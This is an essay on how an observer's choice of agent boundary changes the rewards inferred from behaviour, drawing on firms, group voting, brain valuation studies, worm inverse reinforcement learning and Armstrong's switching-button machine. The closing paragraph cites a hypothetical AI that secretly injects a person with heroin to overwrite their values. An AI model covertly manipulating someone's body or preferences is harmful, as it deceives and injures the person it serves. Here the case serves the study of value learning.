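Economists have long argued over whether to treat a firm as a person, and the best-known case against doing so is Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). They complain that textbook theory treats the firm as a black box that maximises profit, without explaining how the conflicting aims of the people inside produce that result. They instead describe the firm as a legal fiction, something the law treats as an individual for convenience, which serves as a nexus for contracts among real individuals. Those individuals maximise, and the firm's behaviour is the equilibrium that results, much like the behaviour of the wheat market, to which few people would attribute intentions.

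Jensen and Meckling also deny that there is a sensible line between the inside and the outside of a firm. Employees, suppliers, lenders and customers all have contracts with it. A buyer often has a right to redress if a product doesn't work, so the contract continues after the sale, when we usually think of the product as having left the firm. If they are right, it makes little sense for an observer to ask where the firm's boundary really is.

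The effect of the minimum piece rate supports their view, because the new output can be predicted from two maximising individuals and a contract, but not from the firm's supposed objective. They would also reject the interpretation that the workshop pursues its joint surplus badly. One of their main results is that a manager who shares ownership with outside investors will run the firm in a way that makes its total value lower than under a sole owner. They consider this consistent with efficiency, given the cost of monitoring people and writing contracts. Both people in the workshop plan perfectly, and a quarter of the surplus is lost because the owner can choose only the piece rate.

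That arrangement can change while the people stay the same. Suppose the owner charges the worker a fixed fee for the job as well as setting the rate. At a price of 6, the owner can offer a rate of 6 and a fee of 135. The worker then makes 60 units, earns 360, bears 180 in effort, pays the fee, and is left with 45, the same as before. The owner makes nothing on each unit but collects the 135 fee, compared with the old profit of 90. Output now maximises the joint surplus, and it will continue to do so at other prices if the owner offers similar terms. An observer who draws the boundary around this second workshop infers that its reward is the joint surplus, with effort counted at its true cost. The minimum piece rate of 4 makes no difference, because the worker's rate is above it.

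So the same two people can form a firm that behaves like a single agent with their combined interests, or one that doesn't. I think this counts against any general verdict on whether firms have objectives, including Jensen and Meckling's. Their argument also takes the boundary around each person for granted. They explicitly keep the assumption that all individuals maximise, but the case for looking inside the firm could also be made for looking inside the worker.

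Gindis's *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition* presents the 1976 definition as a response to American politics in the early and mid-1970s, which may be why Jensen and Meckling single out the question of whether firms have social responsibilities as misleading. In *From Fictions and Aggregates to Real Entities*, Gindis (2009) objects to the definition itself. He argues that the contract view attributes everything to private agreements and dismisses the law's role in creating a legal entity, and he returns to a theory, popular around 1900, that the firm is a real entity. The workshop example can't help much to settle that dispute, since its numbers would be the same if the owner traded under their own name.

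### The argument for group agents

List and Pettit make the philosophical case for the other side in *Group agency* (2011). They hold that group agents really exist over and above the individuals who compose them. They define an agent as something that has beliefs about its environment, has goals or desires, and can act on the environment to achieve them. They don't think every group of cooperating people qualifies. Their main argument concerns groups that have to reach consistent judgments on connected questions.

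Suppose three partners are deciding whether to buy a second machine for a workshop. Each judges whether demand will hold up, whether they should buy the machine if it does, and whether they should buy it. (The example is invented, but the pattern of votes is the standard one.)

| | Demand will hold | If it holds, buy | Buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partner B | Yes | No | No |
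| Partner C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each partner's judgments are consistent, but the majority's are not. List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts every complete and consistent set of individual judgments, gives all members equal weight, and uses the same rule to settle every proposition solely from the members' judgments on that proposition.

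The partners therefore need a way to depart from the majority. If they vote on the two premises and accept whatever follows, they buy the machine, although two of the three think they shouldn't. If they vote directly on the purchase, they don't buy it. List and Pettit take this to show that a group has a surprising degree of control over its own judgments, and that we can't explain its behaviour from what its members think alone.

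Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, accepts the voting result but denies that it requires a group mind. He takes from Dennett the principle of parsimony that we should credit a system with no more intelligence or rationality than we need to understand its behaviour. Individuals decide which propositions go on the agenda, and they can misstate their judgments to get the outcome they prefer. Partner B can stop the purchase under the premise-based procedure by voting that demand won't hold. An observer who treated the partnership as one agent would then infer that it expected demand to fall, when two of the three partners expected it to hold. Moen argues that such strategic behaviour can damage a group's ability to form true beliefs, which makes the group a worse candidate for agency even as a useful fiction.

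*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) raises a different objection, that List and Pettit's core inference is invalid. They observe that a group must often hold beliefs that few members share, and conclude that nobody can predict facts about the group from facts about its members. But in the example, anyone who has the three ballots and knows the procedure can easily work out whether the partners will buy.

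I find these objections persuasive about the partnership, though List and Pettit are right that the members' attitudes aren't enough by themselves and the observer also needs to know the procedure. In the workshop, the observer similarly needs to know the contract, because the same two people make 30 units under one contract and 60 under another.

The original workshop isn't a good test of List and Pettit's claim, since nobody in it votes or deliberates; the owner sets the rate and the worker responds. Moen describes a use of group language, which Pettit calls a pragmatic fiction, in which the group's attitudes are really those of whoever speaks for it, most obviously a dictator. That matches the derivation rather well, because the reward fitted to the whole firm turned out to be the owner's profit. Pettit calls it a theoretical fiction when we model a group as an agent in order to predict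 it, as scholars of international relations do with states. A tax office that had the workshop's prices and sales but not its payslips would have good reason to use the whole-firm reward in this way, and its predictions would be accurate until a law about pay was passed.

### Windscreen installers on piece rates

Real firms sometimes change the contract but not the job, which gives some idea of how much the boundary matters outside an invented workshop. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied Safelite Glass, the largest installer of car windscreens and windows in the United States. During 1994 and 1995 the company moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates averaging about $20 per unit, with a guaranteed minimum of roughly $11 an hour. The records cover 3,707 installers over 19 months. Because the company phased in the change, Lazear could compare many of the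 same installers under both schemes.

His model of an installer is a more general version of the worker in the workshop. The installer's reward is income minus a cost of effort, and the cost is lower for more able people. Under a piece rate, the installer works until the rate equals the cost of one more unit. Under hourly pay the company sets a minimum standard, and everybody in the model produces exactly that much. An observer who watched only the hourly regime would therefore learn the company's standard and very little about how each installer trades effort against money. (Real installers did differ in output under hourly pay, so the model exaggerates this.)

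After adjusting for the month and year, Lazear found that output per installer was 36% higher under piece rates. When he also compared each installer only with themselves, the rise was 20%. The rest came from changes in the workforce. Productive installers became less likely to leave relative to unproductive ones, and the company could attract more able recruits.

Suppose an observer treats all the installers as one agent. That agent responded to the new pay by producing 36% more. If the observer attributed the whole increase to its preference for money over rest, they would overstate how readily individual installers work harder for pay. The difference is clearer with sick leave. Average paid sick hours fell by almost 60%, but they barely changed for a given installer. The people most likely to take sick leave left, and the company hired people who took less. The workforce, treated as one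 agent, therefore seems to have become much keener to turn up to work, although hardly any individual did.

*Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000), the published version, reports a 44% rise in output per worker, where the working paper reports 36%. Most of the difference is probably due to conversion, because the working paper estimates a change of 0.36 in the logarithm of output, which is strictly a rise of about 43%. The same conversion turns the 20% for a given installer into 22%. This wasn't a randomised experiment, since the company chose to switch lower-wage areas first and new managers had arrived before the change. However, comparing the same installers under both schemes removes the most obvious alternative explanation.

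Profits also rose, so the earlier pay scheme was apparently suboptimal, according to the published abstract. Anyone who wants to treat Safelite as a perfect planner would therefore need a reward under which hourly pay was best before 1994 and piece rates were best afterwards. The company may have disliked the expense of measuring output, and a computer system bought mainly to track stock and reduce delays may then have lowered that expense. A simpler possibility is that new managers were making the decisions. Drawing the boundary around the company leaves one agent whose change of policy needs explaining, whereas drawing it around the managers gives two sets of managers with different ideas about pay.

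When a customer reported a defect, Safelite assigned the repair to a randomly chosen installer in the same shop, who did it without pay. The other installers knew who had done the original job, and they pressed careless colleagues to improve or resign. Under this system, a record of windscreens that don't leak could mean that an installer cares about good work or worries about how colleagues would react to bad work.

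### Fruit pickers and their friends

The same question arises on a much larger scale in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005), which uses the personnel records of a fruit farm. At first the farm paid pickers according to how much they picked compared with their co-workers, so anyone who picked faster reduced everyone else's pay. Later it switched to piece rates, so one picker's speed no longer affected another's pay. The average picker was at least 50% more productive under piece rates. Bandiera and colleagues' explanation is that pickers under the relative scheme partly took into account the harm their effort did to others, especially when they worked alongside friends.

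A hypothetical field of ten pickers, made up of two circles of five friends, shows the effect of the choice of boundary. Each picker brings in 20 crates and is paid 80 times their own output divided by the field's average output. As in the workshop, the family of rewards is money minus $k \times \text{output}^2$.

If each picker is a separate agent who cares only about their own pay and effort, one more crate raises the picker's share but also raises the average slightly, so at 20 crates an extra crate is worth $80 \times 0.9 / 20 = 3.6$. Setting this equal to $2k \times 20$ gives $k = 0.09$. If each circle is the agent instead, it contains half the pickers, so much more of the reward for an extra crate comes from other parts of the same agent. The crate's net value to the circle is only $80 \times 0.5 / 20 = 2$, which gives $k = 0.05$, the same cost of effort as for the worker in the workshop.

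The farmer then introduces a piece rate of 3. A picker with $k = 0.09$ should bring in about 17 crates, fewer than before, while one with $k = 0.05$ should bring in 30, or 50% more than before. The real farm's pickers sped up by at least 50%, so selfishness combined with a strong dislike of effort looks like the wrong explanation.

We could instead keep the boundary around each picker and widen the family of rewards, so that a picker counts each friend's pay and effort equally with their own. This also gives $k = 0.05$ and predicts 30 crates, so output alone can't show whether the five friends are a single agent or five agents who care about one another.

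Bandiera and colleagues also found that pickers held back for the sake of others only when they could see one another's work. This counts against pure altruism, because someone who simply valued their friends' earnings would hold back whether or not anyone was watching. It also counts against treating the circle of friends as a single agent whose reward is its total pay minus effort, unless that agent stops existing whenever its members can't see one another. I think the best remaining explanation puts the boundary back around each picker and places the friends in the environment, where they notice who is picking too fast and can make life unpleasant for them. List and Pettit would probably agree about the boundary, since Moen reports their view as being that people don't form a group agent merely by acting together on intentions based on how they expect others to behave towards them.

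However, friends also affect a worker's productivity when their effort does not affect her pay. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009), in *Social Incentives in the Workplace*, combined a firm's productivity records with data on workers' friendships. Neither the work nor the pay scheme made one worker's earnings depend on another's effort. A worker was significantly more productive alongside friends who were more able than she was, and significantly less productive alongside less able ones.

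None of the rewards for the invented field predicts this. With individual piece rates, a circle's total pay minus effort is the sum of five separate amounts, so each member should pick as much as they would alone. The same is true of five friends who value one another's earnings. To fit the later result, an observer needs a new term, perhaps for the pleasure of keeping pace with a friend or the embarrassment of being left behind. That term makes sense if the agent is an individual picker whose friends are part of the environment. If the agent is the whole circle, the friends' company is internal to it, and the observer has to describe the same behaviour as a preference for its parts to work at similar speeds.

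## A brain region inside a person

The owner and the worker in the workshop each had their own wants, whatever reward an observer attributed to the firm. If the boundary moves inward again, to a part of one person's brain, it's much less obvious that the agent inside it wants anything. But people do talk about temptation as if a part of them wanted something, and Wentworth lists conflicting subsystems among the difficulties of treating a person as a single agent.

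The record in this constructed example consists of two choices that a person makes on the same day. The person chooses £10 today over £12 next week, and £12 in eleven weeks over £10 in ten weeks.

A person who discounts the future at a steady weekly rate would not choose like this. Suppose each week of waiting multiplies the value of money by $d$. The first choice requires $10 > 12d$, so $d$ is below 5/6. The second requires $12d^{11} > 10d^{10}$, so $d$ is above 5/6. Yet the pattern is common, and *What Do I Want and When Do I Want It* cites many psychological and economic studies that document it, after giving almost the same example with €10 and €12 two weeks apart. Sharma and Khan (2021), in *Intertemporal preference reversals are associated with early activation of insula*, gave 24 people pairs of sums with and without an extra delay added to both. The participants chose significantly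 more impulsively when one of the sums was available immediately.

The candidate rewards all have the same form:

$$R = \text{money now} + b \times \text{money later}$$

The number $b$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much delayed money counts. Money now always has a weight of one.

### One formula or two regions

If the whole person is the agent, the first choice requires $b$ to be below 5/6 and the second requires it to be above zero, so any value between the two fits. Someone who starts to wait once next week's sum passes about £14.29 would have $b = 0.7$. The options are then worth 10 and 8.4 in the first choice, and 7 and 8.4 in the second.

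If this person plans perfectly, the 0.7 is part of their values, and they care more about money they can have immediately. But they could instead value money equally whenever it arrives, and have a planner that wrongly shrinks every delayed sum by 30%. The two choices fit both readings, which is an example of planner freedom.

(A smooth curve fits as well. If a sum due in $t$ weeks is worth the amount divided by $1 + kt$, any $k$ above 0.2 reproduces both choices. Under the 0.7 rule a wait of ten weeks is no worse than a wait of one, whereas under the curve it is.)

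Now draw two smaller boundaries inside the person. One brain region, the impatient one, values only immediate money, so its $b$ is 0. The other, the patient one, values money whatever its date, so its $b$ is 1. The brain adds their valuations together, with a weight of 0.3 on the impatient region and 0.7 on the patient one. For a sum of $x$ pounds,

$$\text{today: } 0.3x + 0.7x = x \qquad\qquad \text{later: } 0.3 \times 0 + 0.7x = 0.7x$$

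The whole-person formula gives these same values for every sum and every date, so the two descriptions predict the same choices. Choices alone therefore cannot show whether the person has one valuation or two.

They can't identify the regions either. An impatient region that gives delayed money a weight of 0.4 and has half of the influence also produces a combined weight of 0.7 if the other region gives delayed money a weight of 1, since $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.7$.

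### What a helper would do

A helper who wanted to act on one of these rewards would soon have to choose between them:

| Offer | Whole person, $b = 0.7$ | Patient region, $b = 1$ | Impatient region, $b = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 today or £12 next week | Today | Next week | Today |
| £10 today or £20 next week | Next week | Next week | Today |
| £1 today or £1,000 next week | Next week | Next week | Today |

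Under the whole-person reward, the helper offers quick cash at a moderate price. Swapping next week's £12 for £10 today helps the person, but swapping next week's £20 for £10 today doesn't. Under the patient region's reward, the helper recommends a savings lock, an account the person can't open early. Under the impatient region's reward, the helper would get the person money immediately, whatever it costs them later, and would ruin them within a few months.

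The patient region's column also describes a whole person who values all money equally but plans with a bias. A helper who attributes the behaviour to biased planning would sell the same savings lock as a helper who acts on the patient region's values.

Suppose that in ten weeks the person can choose again, between £10 on the spot and £12 a week later. Today they prefer the £12, and at $b = 0.7$ they'd pay up to £1.40 for a lock that guarantees it (8.4 minus 7). When the day comes, they'd pay up to £1.60 to get out of the lock (10 minus 8.4). So a helper who has decided to serve the whole person must still choose between the person's preferences today and their preferences in ten weeks. The impatient region's preferences don't settle this, because today it's indifferent between two payments that are both far off.

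### What a region can do

So far the regions have been terms in a sum. To treat one as an agent, an observer has to specify what it observes and does. The impatient region receives signals from elsewhere in the brain about the amounts of money on offer, and its only action is to send out a signal, so it never handles the money itself. Its environment includes the patient region, whatever adds the signals together, the person's mouth and hands, and the experimenter who pays the money.

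None of these signals appear in the record of choices. In the workshop, the record listed both piece rates and output, so an observer could see both people's actions. Here the observer also needs a recording from the brain to have a policy from which to infer the region's reward.

Suppose the recording confirms the formula's assumption that the region sends a signal of 10 for £10 today and 0 for any delayed sum. To test whether a perfect planner that wanted only immediate money would send those signals, consider a choice between £10 today and £12 next week. Today's option scores $0.3s + 7$ for a signal of $s$, and the delayed option scores 8.4. Any signal above about 4.7 gets the money today, so 10 is enough.

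When the alternative is £20 next week, the delayed option scores 14. A signal of 10 loses, whereas any signal above about 23.3 would have won. A region that wanted immediate money and planned perfectly would have signalled harder, unless it couldn't or strong signals cost it something. If it kept to 10, a better explanation is a reward for accuracy:

$$R = -(\text{signal} - \text{money on offer today})^2$$

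For each offer, the recorded signal is the only one that maximises this reward. The region now seems to want to report how much money is available at that moment, and no longer seems to want the money itself, since receiving cash does not increase this reward. This reward is outside the original family and is available only because the small boundary makes the signal an action.

### Two valuation systems or one

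Economists call the 0.7 rule quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting. In *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, beta is a single multiplier for everything delayed, and delta is a constant discount for each further unit of delay. The hypothetical person has a beta of 0.7 and a delta of 1. Choices can't show whether two systems produce them, so neuroscientists used brain scanners to look for the systems.

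The 2004 experiment that started the dispute used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Fourteen people chose between a smaller sum sooner and a larger one at least two weeks later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40 and the dates from that day to six weeks ahead, and each person received one of the sums they had chosen. Several areas with strong links to the dopamine system, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the sums was available that day. Areas of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were about equally active whatever the dates, and more active when the choice was hard. When people turned down money available that day for a later sum, these lateral prefrontal and parietal areas were significantly more active than the dopamine-linked ones. When people took the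 earlier sum, the two groups of areas were about equally active.

These two groups of areas look a lot like the impatient and patient regions. *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended the finding to thirsty people choosing between drinks of juice or water, with delays of minutes instead of weeks. This changed the meaning of "now", which in the earlier experiment was the end of the scanning session.

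An immediate sum is also worth more to the person choosing, so a single valuation system would be more active too when such a sum was offered. To allow for this, the 2004 experimenters estimated each option's value at a steady discount of 7.5% a week, removed the effect of value from the scans, and found that the same areas still responded to immediacy. But the constructed person's choices rule out a steady rate. At 7.5% a week, £10 today is worth about 8% more than £10 next week, whereas under the 0.7 rule it's worth 43% more. For someone like that, the correction would remove only a small part of the extra value, and a single system could be responding to the rest.

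Two neuroscientists at New York University published the main rival account in 2007. Their participants chose between a fixed $20 immediately and a larger sum whose size and delay, up to six months, varied from trial to trial. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how quickly delayed money lost value for that person. They found that activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the resulting value of the delayed sum. The earlier work had assigned all three areas to the impatient system. Because the immediate sum never changed, these areas must have been responding to the delayed money, and an impatient region with a $b$ of 0 would not have responded to it.

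Later evidence doesn't all point the same way:

- *Delay discounting without decision-making* reports that neither the medial prefrontal cortex nor the ventral striatum distinguished a reward due in 10 days from one due in 100. That suits a rule on which all delays are alike. The participants were only classifying rewards, though, and may have ignored a difference that didn't matter for the task.
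- *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity*, a meta-analysis, found that impulsive choices and subjective value in general activate largely overlapping areas, including the ventral striatum on both sides. Experiments on patient choices showed no consistent area at all.
- *Arbitration between controlled and impulsive choices* cites studies of diet in which a single area, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, seems to combine how tasty a food is with how healthy it is.

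This makes it unlikely that the ventral striatum values only immediate money. It's weaker evidence that the brain has exactly one valuation system, because whether brain activity correlates with value depends on the formula used to calculate value. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* points out that past studies hadn't checked whether other models of how people decide would better explain activity in the reward system.

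The extra weight on immediate money may also come from outside a valuation region. Sharma and Khan recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found a larger early visual response when an immediate reward was present. If immediate sums get more attention, a valuation region could treat all the signals it receives alike and the person would still be impatient. If the agent's boundary is drawn around that region, the impatience would then come from the agent's environment.

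*The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* reports that magnetic stimulation of one region near the back of the brain affected how people discounted delayed rewards. The proposed explanation is that this region strengthens a person's focus on their own future and passes the result to areas that represent value, such as the striatum. The stimulation therefore changed the agent if the agent is the whole person, but changed the agent's environment if the agent is the striatum.

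If better scanners found two regions with weights of exactly 0.3 and 0.7, the whole-person formula would still fit every choice, and the helper would still have to choose a column of the table. The discovery would show that the smaller boundaries correspond to something real in the brain, which matters a lot to neuroscientists. It wouldn't show that the helper should favour either region's reward over the other's.

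### Worms without a neuron

In animals, researchers can remove a neuron and run the inference again. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues did this with the roundworm *C. elegans* in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (2018). Worms raised at 20 °C with plenty of food later head for 20 °C when placed on a surface that is warmer at one end. The team tracked 80 to 150 worms at a time on such surfaces for an hour.

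They had to decide first what a worm observes. They chose the temperature $T$ and its rate of change $dT$, and left out the worm's position on the plate because worms can't perceive it. They also separated what the worm's body would do without any steering, such as carrying on in roughly the same direction, from the steering itself. In their model the worm plans perfectly, and its policy has the form

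$$\pi(s' \mid s) \propto p(s' \mid s)\, \exp(v(s'))$$

Here $p(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that an unsteered worm moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $v(s')$ is the total future reward, minus the penalty for steering, that the worm can expect from $s'$. The worm enters states with a high $v$ more often than it would by drifting alone. The agent's boundary therefore lies inside the worm's skin, because the momentum of the worm's body belongs to the environment and the agent incurs a penalty for resisting it.

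For well-fed worms, the most desirable state was a steady 20 °C. They favoured getting warmer when below 20 °C and cooler when above it. Yamaguchi and colleagues then repeated the experiment with worms that lacked one type of sensory neuron. Removing the ASI or AWC neurons made little difference. But without the AFD neurons, which respond to changes in temperature, the colder the state, the more desirable it appeared, and the rate of change no longer mattered.

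Removing AFD changed both the worm and its behaviour, so comparing the worm before and after doesn't hold the behaviour fixed. But the new behaviour can itself be interpreted under two boundaries. If the whole animal is the agent, removing AFD seems to have given it a preference for cold. If AFD is outside the boundary and serves as a thermometer, the rest of the worm may still prefer 20 °C but have lost the instrument it used to get there. Yamaguchi and colleagues similarly suggest that worms without AFD may be unable to tell whether a rise or a fall in temperature is favourable. However, losing a thermometer doesn't quite explain why the worms headed for the cold end instead of wandering about. Perhaps some other part of the worm always pulls it towards the cold, and AFD normally outweighs that pull.

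Newer studies mostly keep the boundary around the whole animal and examine its brain afterwards. *NeuRL* (2022) infers a reward from a rat's behaviour and then learns a mapping from its neural signals to that reward. The mapping predicts the rat's behaviour well, but the method couldn't discover that a brain region had a reward of its own, because it fits the signals to the whole rat's reward. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the rewards inferred from mice exploring an arena had a modest correlation of about 0.3 with measured dopamine, equivalent to about 9% of the variation. Many neuroscientists think dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, so even a perfectly inferred reward might not match dopamine closely.

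In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (2026), Jha, Shi and colleagues let the reward change over time. They found that mice hunting crickets switched between a few objectives during a single hunt, and that the rewards of mice in a labyrinth shifted gradually as they learned it. The models predicted actions that the researchers had not used to fit them. These predictions would be the same whether one describes the hunting mouse as one agent with changing objectives or as several agents taking turns to control one body. A similar caution applies to the whole field, since *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the inference as ill-posed.

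### A reward computed inside the body

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning shows an agent receiving reward from its environment. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto proposed that, in an animal, the agent is only the circuit that learns and decides, rather than the whole animal. Food is rewarding only because something in the animal's brain turns eating it into a reward signal. They therefore split the environment into an external part, which is the world beyond the skin, and an internal part, which is the rest of the organism, including whatever computes the reward.

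Yamaguchi and colleagues' starved worms show why this helps. Raised at 20 °C without food, they avoided that temperature instead of seeking it, as fed worms did. With the boundary at the skin, hunger is internal to the agent, so a standard reward can't depend on it, and the observer has to infer opposite values for fed and starved worms. With the boundary around the steering circuit, hunger is part of the environment. One reward can then cover both cases, by making 20 °C attractive when the body is fed and unattractive when it is starved.

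Singh, Lewis and Barto also asked where the internal reward comes from. In one simulation, a creature could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and its evolutionary fitness depended only on how much time it spent not hungry. They searched for the internal reward that would lead the creature to learn the fittest behaviour. The best one depended on thirst as well as hunger, because a creature with limited time to learn does better if drinking is rewarding in itself. An observer who treated the evolutionary process as the agent would infer that only hunger mattered, while one who treated the learning circuit as the agent would find a reward that also depended on thirst.

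In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that the internal reward would give an incomplete account of what a person values, even if neuroscience could eventually measure it. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha's conscious opinions and feelings are secular, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, and she still separates Shabbat from the rest of the week. Aronowitz holds that some of Masha's old values survive in how she divides up her options. Someone who instead chose between spicy and non-spicy food could easily end up with a different meal.

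A circuit that learns from reward has to work with some such division. If another part of the brain supplies it, drawing the boundary tightly around the circuit puts the question "meat or dairy?" in the environment, and the values that Aronowitz finds in that question are no longer part of the agent. She thinks the division often belongs with the agent for open-ended decisions.

The same is true of the delayed-money record. The 0.7 rule sorts every date into "now" or "later". If the person had the same weights but thought in months, so that today and next week both counted as "this month", they would take the £12 in both choices and look entirely patient over a single week.

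In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin asked whether AI systems built to promote human values should promote people's internal reward functions. He found some reason to think this would help people live good lives, but he considered it very uncertain, because psychologists haven't settled how human reward works or how it relates to our desires and preferences. The constructed impatient region shows one way that promoting reward functions could go wrong. If a reward-learning circuit gave delayed money no weight at all, a system that served it would give the person £1 today instead of £1,000 next week.

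### Whether a part of a person can want anything

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argue that only a whole human being or animal can want, believe or decide anything. Neuroscientists who say these things of the brain or its parts commit what they call the mereological fallacy (mereology is the study of parts and wholes). We say that someone wants money because they ask for it, work for it, and are disappointed when it doesn't come. A brain region can't do any of this. On their view, the claim that the ventral striatum wants £10 today is meaningless rather than false, because nothing would count as its being true.

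The write-up of the 2004 imaging experiment compares the limbic system to Aesop's grasshopper, who enjoys the summer, and the prefrontal cortex to the ant, who stores food for the winter. If Bennett and Hacker are right, only a person can be impatient, so we shouldn't take the comparison literally.

Dennett replied that he had drawn the distinction between persons and their parts himself, decades earlier, and that it doesn't support Bennett and Hacker's conclusion. He agrees that no part of the brain has beliefs and desires in the full sense. But he says scientists can credit a part with a version of them that lacks most of what we associate with a person's wants, and then explain how still simpler parts produce it. Nobody is tempted to describe the simplest parts in these terms. Whether such descriptions are worth using depends on whether they help to explain and predict behaviour, and he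 doesn't think the rules of ordinary English can decide that in advance.

Dennett's reply seems right as a defence of the science. An engineer can call a region's reward a function that best explains its signals without saying that the region "wants" anything. But even on Dennett's terms, a helper has very little reason to act on that reward, for example by spending someone's savings. The constructed impatient region does one thing in response to one kind of input, like a simple thermostat, and the accuracy reward explained its signals better than a desire for money did.

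If Bennett and Hacker's objection succeeds, it removes both regions from the helper's table and leaves the whole person as the only agent whose wants could count. It doesn't remove the savings lock, because a whole person who values all money equally but plans with a bias makes the same choices as one who values immediacy, and the rules for using the word "want" don't determine which of them took the £10.

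## A machine whose behaviour is switched by an outside button

Stuart Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an invented machine, H, that presses button B(0) every turn until an outsider presses a third button, X. H then presses B(1) every turn until the outsider presses X again, which switches it back to B(0). H keeps switching this way with each press of X until it shuts off after a fixed number of turns. It can't press X itself. This is H's whole algorithm, so missing data can't explain a disagreement over its values, as it might for a brain region, which scientists understand poorly.

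Armstrong then asks what H values, and suggests three rewards that seem natural:

- R(0) gives a point for each press of B(0).
- R(1) gives a point for each press of B(1).
- R(2) gives a point for B(0) while the number of presses of X is even, and a point for B(1) while it is odd.

### Ten turns with one press of X

In a run constructed for this comparison, H operates for ten turns and the outsider presses X once, after turn four.

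| | Turns 1–4 | Turns 5–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button H presses | B(0) | B(1) | |
| Points under R(0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Points under R(1) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Points under R(2) | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Ten points were available under each reward, and a perfect planner would have collected all of them. So if we draw the boundary around H and assume perfect planning, R(2) is the only one of the three rewards that fits the behaviour.

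R(2) is guaranteed full marks because it is H's own algorithm rewritten as a list of scores. It gets ten points no matter when or how often the outsider presses X. The totals for R(0) and R(1) depend on the outsider. If they had pressed X again after turn seven, H would have gone back to B(0) for the last three turns, and R(0) would have outscored R(1) by 7 to 3 with no change to H.

A reader of a later repost of Armstrong's essay asked why these three rewards are more natural than a constant, or than the total number of presses of either button. The total also gives ten points here, but it would give ten whichever buttons H pressed, so, like the zero reward, it can't be used to infer which button H prefers. The candidates here are therefore only rewards that give one point a turn for pressing one particular button, where which button earns the point can depend on anything outside the agent's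 boundary.

### Three stories about X

Armstrong interprets each reward with a story. Under R(0), H wants to press B(0), and X is like coercive brain surgery that the outsider uses to force H to do something else. Under R(1), H wanted to press B(1) all along, but annoying social obligations made it press B(0) for four turns until X released it from them. Under R(2), X changes which of the two buttons gives H pleasure.

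If X interferes with the agent, turns five to ten are no evidence of what H wants. If X removes a constraint, the first four turns are no evidence. If X is a fact that H's values depend on, as a person's wish for an umbrella depends on rain, all ten turns count. An observer who scores only the turns on which H was free to act will give R(0) 4 out of 4, R(1) 6 out of 6 and R(2) 10 out of 10. These scores can't be used to decide which interpretation is right, because the observer has to assume one to know which turns to score.

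Alcohol is an everyday example of such a button. Some people think drink makes a person say things they don't mean, and others think it frees them to say what they do mean. A third view is that people want different things when they're drunk. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong asks whether drunken behaviour reveals our true values, and answers by asking whether we want it to. He points out that giving weight to drunk values is a decision, and that people will probably make it sober.

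Persuasion can be just as hard to classify. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, observes that most people see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation between people who disagree, but generally object to brainwashing. He then asks what we should think if the two are the same thing.

### Including the person who presses X

If we enlarge the boundary to include the outsider, the composite agent can press either button on any turn, because the outsider can switch H over whenever they like. The state of X is now internal to the agent, like the wear on the walker's stick, so a standard reward can't depend on it, but it can depend on the turn number, which is still outside the boundary. The composite agent pressed B(0) four times and then B(1) six times, so if it is a perfect planner, its reward must favour B(0) up to turn four and B(1) afterwards.

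This reward also scores ten. The presses are the same as before, but the preference now depends on the date instead of X.

The two rewards predict different behaviour in other runs. If the outsider waits until after turn seven to press X, R(2) favours B(0) for seven turns, which is what H will do, whereas the dated reward favours B(1) from turn five. If H alone is the agent, an observer can reject the dated reward at once, because H's algorithm contains no instruction to switch after turn four. If the agent is the composite, the observer would also need to know the outsider's policy, and a single run provides very little evidence of that policy. The outsider may have pressed X in response to an unrelated event, such as a kettle boiling, in which case the composite agent's preference depends on that event.

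Or perhaps the outsider wanted B(1) from the start and took four turns to find X. A perfect planner would not need time to find it, so the observer has to infer that the composite agent liked B(0) for those four turns, although the outsider, who is part of that agent, never did.

### If someone removes X

If someone takes X away before the run starts, H will press B(0) on all ten turns. That result is good under some of the four rewards but not under others.

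| Reward | Best presses without X | Score for what H does |
|---|---|---|
| R(0) | B(0) every turn | 10 |
| R(1) | B(1) every turn | 0 |
| R(2) | B(0) every turn | 10 |
| Dated reward | B(0) four times, then B(1) six times | 4 |

Under R(0), removing X protects H and raises its score from 4 to 10. Under R(1) it traps H in its obligations for good, and a helper should put X back and press it before the first turn. R(2) favours the same presses as R(0), but a helper who accepts R(2) has no reason to remove X, since H gets ten points either way. A helper who accepts the dated reward should find the composite agent another way to switch after turn four. (X was inside that agent's boundary, so removing it also changes the agent, as the minimum piece rate changed the workshop.)

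Armstrong describes a human counterpart to H in *Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values*. An AI can secretly inject someone with heroin. The person will choose a feast if they are not injected and more heroin if they are. Armstrong scores heroin 1 for pleasure and the feast 1/3. For enjoyment, meaning pleasure that common judgement endorses as genuine, he scores heroin 0 and the feast 1/2.

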